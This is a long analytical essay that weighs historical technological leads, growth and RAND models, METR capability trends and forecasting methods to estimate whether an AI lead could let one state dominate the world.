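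Britain also failed to keep its methods to itself. It prohibited skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, left for America anyway in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. The United States passed Britain in total manufacturing between 1880 and 1900, and Germany did so by 1913. Britain's lead lasted about a century, depending on when one starts counting.

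### The White House chooses a reference class

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, asks whether AI will cause a second "Great Divergence". Historians use this term for the way industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The paper finds the United States ahead on most measures. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, though the Chinese state also spends heavily. The paper says that the administration is laying the groundwork for American "AI dominance". *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the president's 2026 economic report, also compares AI with industrialisation.

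Using the Great Divergence as the reference class favors the government's existing policy. It compares all the industrial countries with those that industrialised late or not at all. Early movers did very well by that comparison, so it suggests moving fast. If the Council had compared Britain with Germany and the United States, the same history would have shown a leader whose rivals overtook it. The paper seems to use "dominance" to mean leadership in technology and markets, which is much weaker than hegemony.

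The paper's growth estimates are also well below what dominance would require. The Council collects forecasts in which AI raises GDP by between about 1% and 45%, mostly over ten years. Even if the United States gained the full 45% and China gained nothing, the relative change would be much smaller than Britain's threefold or fourfold lead in manufacturing per person, which did not let it dictate to France or Prussia. The Council also mentions one scenario in which AI can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year, which would make it more than six times as large after five years. But the paper largely excludes such AI, so it provides little evidence about the case that people who worry about dominance have in mind.

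### Four years alone with the bomb

The United States had, at least on paper, a total lead in nuclear weapons over a peer, the Soviet Union. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other state had one until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. During those four years, the United States could have threatened to destroy Soviet cities unless Moscow withdrew from Eastern Europe or accepted inspections that would stop it from building a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued at the time for using the threat of war to bring nuclear weapons under international control.

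In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American government's plan for nuclear control to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own all dangerous nuclear facilities, no state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States did not issue an ultimatum.

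One reason was that the United States had very few bombs. According to declassified figures, it had two in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. A trained team needed about two days to assemble each of the early ones. Until 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them, and those aircraft needed foreign bases to reach most Soviet targets. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

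The other main military problem was the Soviet army, which already occupied Eastern Europe and which American planners expected to overrun most of the Continent if war came. The United States had cut its own forces from 12 million to about 1.5 million within two years of the end of the war, because voters wanted the troops home. Moscow could therefore retaliate by invading Western Europe, even before it had nuclear weapons.

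President Truman was also reluctant to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon, and he kept the stockpile under a civilian agency. A surprise attack on a recent ally would have been very hard to justify to the American public. A more ruthless government with the same arsenal might have made demands that Truman didn't, so the episode is evidence about American politics as well as about the bomb.

The American nuclear monopoly probably made Stalin more cautious. When he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, he did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied it, and he lifted the blockade after eleven months. But the monopoly did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or loosen the Soviet hold on the rest of Eastern Europe.

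The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists were able and well funded, and they had help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American project. Their first bomb was largely a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Even then, the United States remained far ahead, with about 300 bombs in 1950 against perhaps five, and the Soviet Union had little ability to strike American cities until the mid-1950s. If we date the end of the lead from mutual deterrence instead of the first Soviet test, it lasted about a decade. The United States still did not come to control Soviet policy during that time.

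The table compares these leads, with Spain and Portugal listed separately because their results were so different.

| Lead | Size | Length | What the leader gained | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain over the Aztecs and Incas | Steel, horses, guns and armed ships against people who had none of them, plus immunity to smallpox | Decades | Two empires and their silver | Peoples beyond the two empires who adopted horses and guns, and rival European states |
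| Portugal in the Indian Ocean | Better-armed ships and stronger forts, with little advantage inland | About a century | Ports and payments from merchants | Strong land powers, then Dutch and English fleets |
| Britain in industry | Three to four times the manufacturing output per person of its main rivals in 1860 | About a century | Sea power, colonies and trade concessions | A small army, limited aims and the industrialisation of its rivals |
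| The United States in nuclear weapons | A complete monopoly, but only 50 bombs by 1948 | Four years | Some security for Western Europe | Too few bombs and bombers, the Soviet army, restraint at home and then the Soviet bomb |

Only Spain, which had a lead over the Aztecs and Incas, gained outright control of the leading states it faced. Britain and the United States faced rivals that understood the new technology and could build it themselves, and neither made an all-out attempt to dominate them.

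### Leads that produced no dominance

Four famous cases can't give a base rate, partly because dominance helps make a lead famous. Suppose 100 states have held large technological leads and ten went on to dominate their rivals. If people remember nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, half of the leads they remember ended in dominance, although the true rate is 10%.

It isn't hard to find leads that came to much less:

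- From the 670s the Byzantine Empire had Greek fire, a liquid that burned on water. It kept the recipe secret for centuries, and the weapon helped to save Constantinople from two Arab sieges, but the empire never recovered Egypt.
- Song China had the most advanced gunpowder weapons in the world, and the Mongols conquered it anyway.
- Between 1405 and 1433 Ming China sent fleets as far as East Africa that no other state could have matched, and then stopped.
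- France introduced a rifle with smokeless powder in 1886, which let soldiers shoot further without giving away their position. Germany had its own by 1888.
- Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed every other, in 1906. Germany began building similar ships the following year.
- Germany had the first long-range ballistic missile in 1944 and lost the war eight months after it began firing them.

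Britain's telegraph network is an example from the years when its industrial lead was shrinking. In an essay on AI and the concentration of power, Reddy writes that Britain built a system of undersea cables that landed mostly on its own territory. In August 1914 it cut Germany's cables, which forced German messages onto routes that Britain could read or block. This gave Britain an advantage in the war, but it shrank as radio improved and other countries laid their own cables. Reddy thinks that countries that depend on foreign AI could face similar pressure. If so, an AI lead might give a state a great deal of leverage over others without ending their independence.

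The conquests after 1500 also include forgotten failures. Kokotajlo defended his choice of cases by saying that the conquistadors had few failed attempts to set against their successes. A reader of his follow-up post objected that Europeans had much more trouble with the fragmented Maya and achieved little in Japan or China. The last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Hoffman mentions the Angolan kingdom of Ndongo, which Spain and Portugal failed to conquer, and the nomads of the American plains, who fought on into the nineteenth century. The books Dyck reviews include one on Pedro de Alvarado's unsuccessful expedition to Peru and another on the Welsers, a German banking family that held Venezuela for less than twenty years.

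Hindsight also affects which leads seem large enough to count. Smokeless powder now looks minor because Germany caught up in two years, but in 1886 it alarmed the German army. A fair sample would have to select leads by how large they appeared at the time.

Such a sample would also include some obscure successes. In New Zealand in the 1820s, the Ngāpuhi people acquired hundreds of muskets before most of their neighbours and killed or enslaved thousands of them, but the neighbours bought muskets too, and the Ngāpuhi lost their advantage within about fifteen years. In Hawaii, Kamehameha used cannon, muskets and two captured British sailors to conquer most of the islands by 1795, even though his rivals also had some guns. The last independent ruler submitted to him in 1810, and his kingdom lasted more than seventy years after his death.

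## How would a lead in AI differ from earlier leads?

Many earlier technological leads faded because rivals copied the technology. A lead in AI might grow instead, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. AI could also make it easier to govern conquered people and to fight without large armies. If these features matter most, the historical frequencies of dominance are too low to use as estimates for AI. But software is easier to copy than a battleship, and no country can yet make advanced chips on its own, which suggests that the frequencies are too high. We don't know whether other features, such as AI's effect on how quickly coalitions form, should raise or lower the estimate.

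### Outgrowing the world without a war

The most developed argument that AI would be different is about economic growth. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could grow to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He regards this as a possible route to a decisive strategic advantage.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. Davidson expects this to end once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. A country could then spend its output on more machine labour, which would produce more output, which would pay for more labour. Growth would become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. He illustrates this with the equation

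Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time in years and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output, everyone else together has 40, and k is 0.0005. At first, the leader grows at 3% a year and the others at 2%.

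| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the divergence comes in the last few years. The equation gives infinite output soon after year 33, so it can't hold indefinitely. Davidson's argument requires only that the equation hold until output is doubling every couple of years or faster.

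Trade complicates this, because countries that trade heavily grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% traded with one another, they would outgrow it, so a leader needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Davidson thinks the United States might get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution by his account, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. That multiple looks generous, because Britain had about 9% of world output in 1870. An eightfold rise would have to start from about 1%, which is roughly Britain's estimated share in 1500, long before the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, though, so a bloc would not need such a rise.

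Even a leader with more than half of world output would need foreign parts and machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader keeps its share of world output and then outgrows the rest, and the loss is brief if output soon doubles every year or even every week. The leader could also decouple gradually, or use the threat of decoupling to get better terms. His example assumes that every country suffers equally, but a country cut off from the Dutch machines that print advanced chips might suffer more than its former partners.

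Davidson finds the objection that technology spreads more convincing. A leader has to discover new technologies, but other countries can copy them, and Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by doing so. When the American company OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing time, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Customers can also train their own models on the output of any model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

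The leader's own companies would spread the technology further. American firms with very capable AI would still need workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI instructs German workers in German factories, so the first advanced robots are built in Germany. To prevent this spread, the US government would have to block profitable sales and make Americans poorer in the short run. It might do so if a small group seized power and had obedient AI run the economy. Davidson thinks the United States and its allies would be more likely to extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The winner would then be an alliance, and the system would be hegemonic only if one member controlled the others' foreign policy.

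Members of such a bloc might worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Davidson's second argument is about resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would dwarf every other economy. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything. Davidson is more confident that space could make an existing lead permanent. A leader with 90% of world output would eventually run out of technologies to discover, and other countries would then catch up unless it had already claimed 90% of the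 solar system. The dominance in the historical record eventually ended, so if Davidson is right about this, AI dominance could last longer than the record suggests.

He deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent any of this. That is a large omission in a comparison with history, because states have often fought over smaller shifts in power. A nuclear-armed state that saw its share of world output falling towards 1% would have a strong reason to sabotage AI projects or threaten war early.

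### Would copying speed up too?

One commenter on the essay thought that Davidson overestimated diffusion. If AI let one country innovate at 100 times the normal pace, engineers elsewhere would still take months or years to reverse-engineer its products, and their copies would be obsolete by the time they were finished. Spying would also become harder, because no human would know the important secrets. On this view, a six-month lead might equal 50 years of ordinary military progress, and even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

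Davidson replied that the laggards would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention. The reader answered that AI six months behind the leader's would be far too slow at such a pace. Davidson largely accepted this for the period of fastest software progress, but he expected other countries to get AI about as good as the leader's once that period ended, before most of the new factories were built. Firms such as ASML could also refuse to cooperate unless they got a large share of the profits, and foreign governments could tax whatever was made on their territory.

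Davidson and the reader eventually agreed that a leader could outgrow the world if it gained more than half of the world's useful physical capital before others caught up in software. They disagreed about whether factories and robots could multiply fast enough for this. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, though he later thought faster growth was more plausible. The reader thought a few months might be enough.

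### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models when an early lead in AGI fades and when it reinforces itself. The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in AI quality, AI adoption, computing hardware and, in some versions, other capital. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

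If hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, the model reduces to two equations. Let x be the gap in AI quality and z the gap in use, both measured in logarithms. In simplified notation,

yearly change in x = ax + βz

yearly change in z = ρx + bz.

The number a is negative if the follower tends to catch up in quality and positive if better AI speeds up its own improvement. The number b plays the same role for use and is always negative in the study. β measures how much use improves quality, and ρ measures how much quality encourages use. The lead grows if a + b is greater than zero or if βρ is greater than ab.

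For example, suppose gaps in quality close at 15% a year and gaps in use at 20%, so ab is 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows, even though better AI does not directly speed up AI research. When hardware is scarce, a leader can still extend its lead by using its extra income to add chips and data centres faster than the follower can.

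Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the lead tended to disappear. In the rest, it tended to grow, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. The hundredfold gap was more common with longer head starts, appearing in about 42% of runs with a three-month head start and 60% of runs with a two-year one.

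About half of the runs reached a hundredfold gap, the same share as in the count of state systems, but neither figure is a probability of dominance. Sytsma drew the parameter a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 runs, or five in eight, should have had a positive value. In those runs, the gap in AI quality reinforces itself and the lead always grows. They account for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, so roughly 78% of them reached it, compared with about 5% of the rest. A forecaster who uses the model therefore has to decide how likely self-reinforcing progress is, because the model doesn't estimate it. The model has no historical data for β and ρ either, so Sytsma drew both evenly from zero to one.

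Whether the follower can recover also depends on the assumption of self-reinforcing progress. In further runs, the follower began to restrict the leader's computing power and hardware once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% of cases with it. A real follower might not have that much control over the leader's supplies.

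The model leaves out alliances, so the follower can't look for partners as it falls behind. It also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can control it. Sytsma does not claim that a rich bloc could force a poor one to obey, and North Korea's example suggests that a poor bloc with nuclear weapons could refuse.

### What is a six-month lead worth?

In the nineteenth century a lead of a few months was worth almost nothing. An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, so six months of growth makes it only 1% larger. In general, if a capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months is worth a factor of

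2^(L/D).

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that METR's time horizons, which come largely from software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a developer with a six-month lead would have a model with a time horizon about 3.2 times as long as its rival's. If doubling took a year, the same lead would make it about 1.4 times as long.

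Both rates could apply to one country at once. If its software doubled every 3.6 months and its physical capital doubled yearly, as in Davidson's earlier estimate, a six-month lead would make its AI about three times as capable by this measure but give it only 40% more factories and robots.

None of these factors measures military power. A model that can finish software tasks three times as long does not triple an army's missiles, the number of submarines it can find or its chance of winning. Equal multiples of task length also do not necessarily mean equal progress in AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

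The value of a lead depends on how quickly AI time horizons double, and METR's estimate of this doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

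### How fast AI is improving and spreading

The clearest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

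Forecasters disagree about what this implies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and they now expect AI to be able to replace all of a leading company's human AI researchers in 2027. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but he changed his view of whether progress would then keep accelerating only moderately. The doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would cancel the benefit of extra AI labour, though he thinks a shortage could still take effect later.

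Acceleration helps one state dominate only if its rivals don't accelerate as well. A Chinese company could keep pace by automating its own research, either with an AI it developed or with stolen technology. Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, also think China could probably steal the method for training such an AI, and perhaps the finished model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so these models give a rough measure of how fast capability spreads. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, these lags would correspond to time horizons shorter by factors of about 1.8 and 3.1, though Raschka's benchmarks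 don't measure time horizons.

The lag is longer in some areas that matter for security. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed by more than half a year in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). But the lag in time horizons may be shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, treating this as a 1.74-fold difference in time horizon, and finds that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Kinniment and colleagues more recently found a doubling time of 3.6 months for the leading models, which are closed, so the lag may not be shrinking.

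All these comparisons use released models. Anthropic and its competitors also have stronger, unreleased models, so the true gap between a leader and its rivals may be wider.

How much a leader could slow its rivals depends partly on how they keep up. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, according to one American official, Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. If the American official is right, the United States could widen its lead by restricting access to its best models, at some cost in sales.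 If Chinese companies rely mainly on their own research, restrictions would achieve much less.

### The old conditions with AI added

Past conquerors needed officials, police and soldiers to hold what they took. Suppose a province pays 100 a year in taxes but costs 70 to garrison and 50 to administer and police, so that holding it loses 20 a year. If AI halves the cost of administration and policing, the province yields a surplus of 5, and conquest starts to add to the conqueror's power. AI can already translate intercepted messages, check tax records and search camera footage on a scale that no staff of officials could match. Lower administrative costs would make past frequencies of dominance too low as estimates for AI-enabled dominance, at least where cost limited earlier empires. AI may do less against nationalism, since a government that can identify its opponents may still be unable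 to make people accept its rule.

AI could also make a conquered population less valuable to its conqueror. Qin wanted households it could tax and conscript. Sytsma points out that if AI can replace human labour completely, people keep economic value only through the capital and AI they own. A conqueror would then care more about energy, minerals and factories than about people, and would have less reason to treat them well.

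Rulers have also needed their own people as soldiers and taxpayers. A government with autonomous weapons and an automated economy would need fewer soldiers and could raise money without taxing many workers. That would remove one of the main restraints on past leaders, so the historical frequency of dominance would again underestimate how likely it is with AI. The government would still depend on the people who make its chips, run its power stations and maintain its weapons, but there would be fewer of them and they might be easier to control.

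A rival's ministry can download an AI model in an afternoon, which is much easier than rebuilding a tax system. But it gains little until it reorganises its work around the model, and officials and officers who stand to lose their jobs have the same reason to resist as the nobles who opposed reform in Qin's rivals. If AI continues to spread within months, past frequencies of dominance are probably too high as estimates for AI. They are more likely too low if the leader keeps its best models secret and uses them mainly to build better ones.

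Coalitions are the hardest condition to judge. Two years of negotiation and rearmament would allow nearly seven doublings at METR's rate, so the members could end up prepared for a threat that had already changed. AI could help governments notice a threat earlier and check whether their partners are keeping an agreement. It could also help the leader produce convincing forgeries and tailor its offers to each member, as Qin did with rumours and bribes. The states around Qin had plenty of warning and still rarely fought together, so faster analysis might not have saved them.

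### The case for expecting less change

Sceptics can accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that it will transform the balance of power as quickly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecast length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. If AI companies get much less from their models than benchmarks suggest, armies and ministries will probably do no better.

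Progress has also been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that tasks whose results are hard to verify may not have seen the same gains. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Many problems in war and diplomacy are also hard to verify; a general, for example, can't try an invasion repeatedly and keep the version that works.

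Physical construction is even slower. Sytsma estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. Even smartphones, which people adopted unusually fast, took four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption. If a leader needs several years to turn better AI into better weapons, a rival six months behind in software has time to catch up before the weapons are ready.

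AI might shorten those delays by designing factories and directing robots. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. But that finding concerns research inside a company that already has its computers. Permits, mines, power lines and shipyards involve many more people, some of them in countries that may not want the leader to succeed.

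Those countries could also act together without fighting. The Netherlands and Taiwan could cut off machines or chips in a day, far faster than past coalitions could raise an army. A trading bloc of all other countries would start with about three-quarters of world output if it opposed the United States alone, but less than half if it opposed the United States and its allies. An American government that used its AI lead to bully its allies could therefore lose the majority that Davidson's argument requires.

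## How can a forecaster use such a record?

AI could make dominance more or less common than it used to be, so a forecaster can't simply copy a past frequency. But past frequencies have improved forecasts in other fields, including some where the people involved thought their case was unique.

### Where base rates have helped

Daniel Kahneman illustrated the point with a school textbook he helped write in Israel in the 1970s. His team expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the others had needed at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. He and Amos Tversky recommended the outside view as a remedy for such mistakes.

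Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes reference class forecasting, a procedure for public works based on this idea. A planner collects similar past projects, works out how far they went over budget, and adds enough to the new budget to give it the desired chance of covering the cost. If half of past road projects overran by 20% or more, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget adds 20%.

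Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 British transport projects approved after that date with an official review of 50 earlier public projects. The average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Estimates might have improved anyway, so Park also looked at 68 American projects whose planners did not use the method. The British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did. The American planners aimed for a 70% chance, and 53% of their projects stayed within budget.

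Some of the British improvement may come from larger budgets rather than better foresight, and Park's data leave out cancelled projects. The method corrected the average, but individual results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so a minister still had little idea of how any one project would turn out.

Other evidence on the method is mixed. *Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management* compared it with the usual techniques on real projects and found it the most accurate for cost and time. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* followed a budgeting process that used the method, and argued that nobody can estimate costs without bias and that attempts to remove the bias are futile.

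The best evidence from international politics comes from four forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Chang, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or up to an hour of it, and reported the results in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). Each year the volunteers chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and those trained in probability averaged 0.38. Across the four tournaments, training cut error by 6% to 12%.

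The training covered several principles, including comparison classes, another name for reference classes. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that cited comparison classes averaged 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts that cited any principle. The gap is large, but forecasters chose when to cite a comparison class, and they may have done so mostly where a good one was easy to find.

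One result from the first year favors the inside view. The researchers taught a separate group to question assumptions, identify causes, and imagine the best and worst cases. That group's error fell by 11%, about the same as the 10% drop in the group that studied comparison classes and other statistical principles. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that disciplined thinking about probability improves forecasts, but they don't show that base rates beat careful reasoning about causes.

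These successes also came from fields with many similar cases and fairly quick feedback. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?* calls collecting enough similar projects the main challenge in applying Flyvbjerg's method, and there are far more roads than state systems. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* revised the original British figures using much more data. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, people develop forecasting skill only with practice in an environment stable enough to learn from, and the tournament's forecasters saw their scores as each question closed. No one has had such feedback on a forecast of world domination.

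### Averaging and partial pooling

The simplest way to use several reference classes is to average their rates. The five invented rates for a state with a large lead in AI ran from 3% for modern Europe to 50% for all state systems and averaged about 24%. A forecaster who puts 40% of the weight on the world since 1945, 30% on technological leaders and 10% on each of the others gets 18%. Another who puts half the weight on all state systems and splits the rest evenly gets about 34%.

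Averaging the rates limits the damage from one badly chosen class. With five equally weighted classes, a rate that is 20 percentage points too high raises the average by only four points. But averaging works best when the errors in the rates are independent, and these classes overlap. For example, modern Europe is both a class of its own and one of the systems in the largest class. The rates also have to measure the same thing, so a forecaster should not average a share of decades with a success rate.

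Partial pooling lets related classes inform one another. Return to the invented example in which 20 of 40 past bids for dominance succeeded but all five European bids failed. Treating Europe separately gives it a success rate of 0%, and putting every bid in one pool gives it 50%. Partial pooling uses

estimate = w × (rate in the class) + (1 − w) × (overall rate), where w = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of cases in the class, and k is larger when the classes resemble one another more. If k is 5, then w is one half for Europe and its estimate is 25%. The other 35 bids have a success rate of 57%, and their estimate is only slightly lower, at 56%, because a larger class's own success rate gets more weight.

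A forecaster should base k on how much the known classes differ, but two classes are too few to determine it. Europe's estimated success rate would be 8% with a k of 1 and 40% with a k of 20.

The class of states with a large AI lead in a nuclear-armed world has no members, so n and w are both zero and the formula returns the overall rate of 50%. That is a sensible starting point only for someone who knows nothing about how this class differs from the others. Partial pooling also shows how uncertain the starting point is. If the rates of different classes follow a beta distribution (a common model for unknown proportions) with a mean of 50% and a k of 5, the rate for a new class could plausibly lie anywhere from 12% to 88%.

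### Giving old cases less weight

Medical researchers sometimes add data from an earlier trial to a new one but count each old patient as only a fraction of a new patient. A forecaster can discount old state systems in the same way by giving them a weight δ, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully relevant).

Suppose that five of eight past systems became hegemonic. If the underlying rate is θ, the probability of that record is proportional to θ⁵(1 − θ)³. Discounting raises this expression to the power δ, which multiplies both counts by the weight. At a weight of 0.2, the eight systems count as one hegemony and 0.6 of a system that stayed balanced. Adding them to a uniform prior gives a mean of

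(1 + 5δ)/(2 + 8δ) = (1 + 1)/(2 + 1.6) ≈ 0.56.

The 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.94. The unweighted mean was 0.60, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.86, so discounting hardly changes the mean but makes the interval much wider.

The result changes a good deal with a different prior. The sceptical prior in the table, which has a mean of 10%, is the view someone would reach by starting from the uniform prior and then seeing eight independent systems stay balanced.

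| Weight on the old systems | Uniform prior: mean (95% interval) | Sceptical prior: mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (2.5% to 97.5%) | 10% (0.3% to 34%) |
| 0.2 | 56% (11% to 94%) | 17% (2% to 43%) |
| 0.5 | 58% (21% to 91%) | 25% (7% to 50%) |
| 1 | 60% (30% to 86%) | 33% (14% to 56%) |

A uniform prior is less neutral than it sounds, because it puts the average chance of hegemony at 50%. A forecaster who gives the historical record zero weight, because they think Assyria and Qin are irrelevant to AI, still gets 50% unless they also change the prior. The weight matters much more with the sceptical prior, because the historical rate of hegemony differs more from that prior's average.

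In medicine, results from new patients can indicate how far to trust results from earlier ones. Forecasters of AI-enabled dominance have no new cases, so the weight they give each old state system is a judgement. A weight of 0.2 means that a forecaster would exchange five old systems for one that fully resembled the present, and people can at least argue about whether that ratio is right.

Discounting makes an estimate less certain, but it doesn't correct a bias. If conquest was easier when wealth came from farmland, the old rate is too high for a modern economy, and a low weight reduces the overestimate without removing it. The 56% is also the chance that a system becomes hegemonic at some point in its history, which may last many centuries, so for a 20-year forecast it is better to discount a transition rate. Five transitions in 3,000 system-years, weighted at 0.2, become one in 600 system-years.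 The estimated chance in 20 years is still 3.3%, but its interval widens from about 1–7.5% at full weight to about 0.1–17%.

### Stating the question

"Will AI let one state dominate the world?" is too vague to forecast because it doesn't specify the state, the degree of control, the date or the size of the lead. For example, suppose that at the end of 2030 the best American AI systems are at least a year ahead of any other country's. What is the chance that at the end of 2045 the US government effectively controls the foreign policy of most other states, including China?

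Each of those details can change the answer. Without the words "including China", the United States could satisfy the condition without controlling any nuclear rival. Asking about any state instead of the United States would raise the probability, and a lead of three months would probably lower it. The question also needs a definition of effective control. One test might be whether other governments can join a rival alliance or buy a rival's weapons without American permission.

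A forecast should also be conditional on the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters judged a global AI-related catastrophe roughly five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. They weren't forecasting dominance, but a forecast of dominance that averages over fast and slow progress could hide a similar difference.

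A forecaster can then break the question into steps. The percentages below are invented, and each assumes that the United States has the one-year lead and that everything in the rows above it has happened.

| Link | Illustrative chance | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The government controls the leading AI | 60% | Law, politics and earlier state technology projects |
| The lead produces overwhelming military or economic strength | 40% | AI research, industrial capacity and earlier technological leads |
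| The government tries to dominate other states | 50% | Its aims and institutions, with some help from past leaders |
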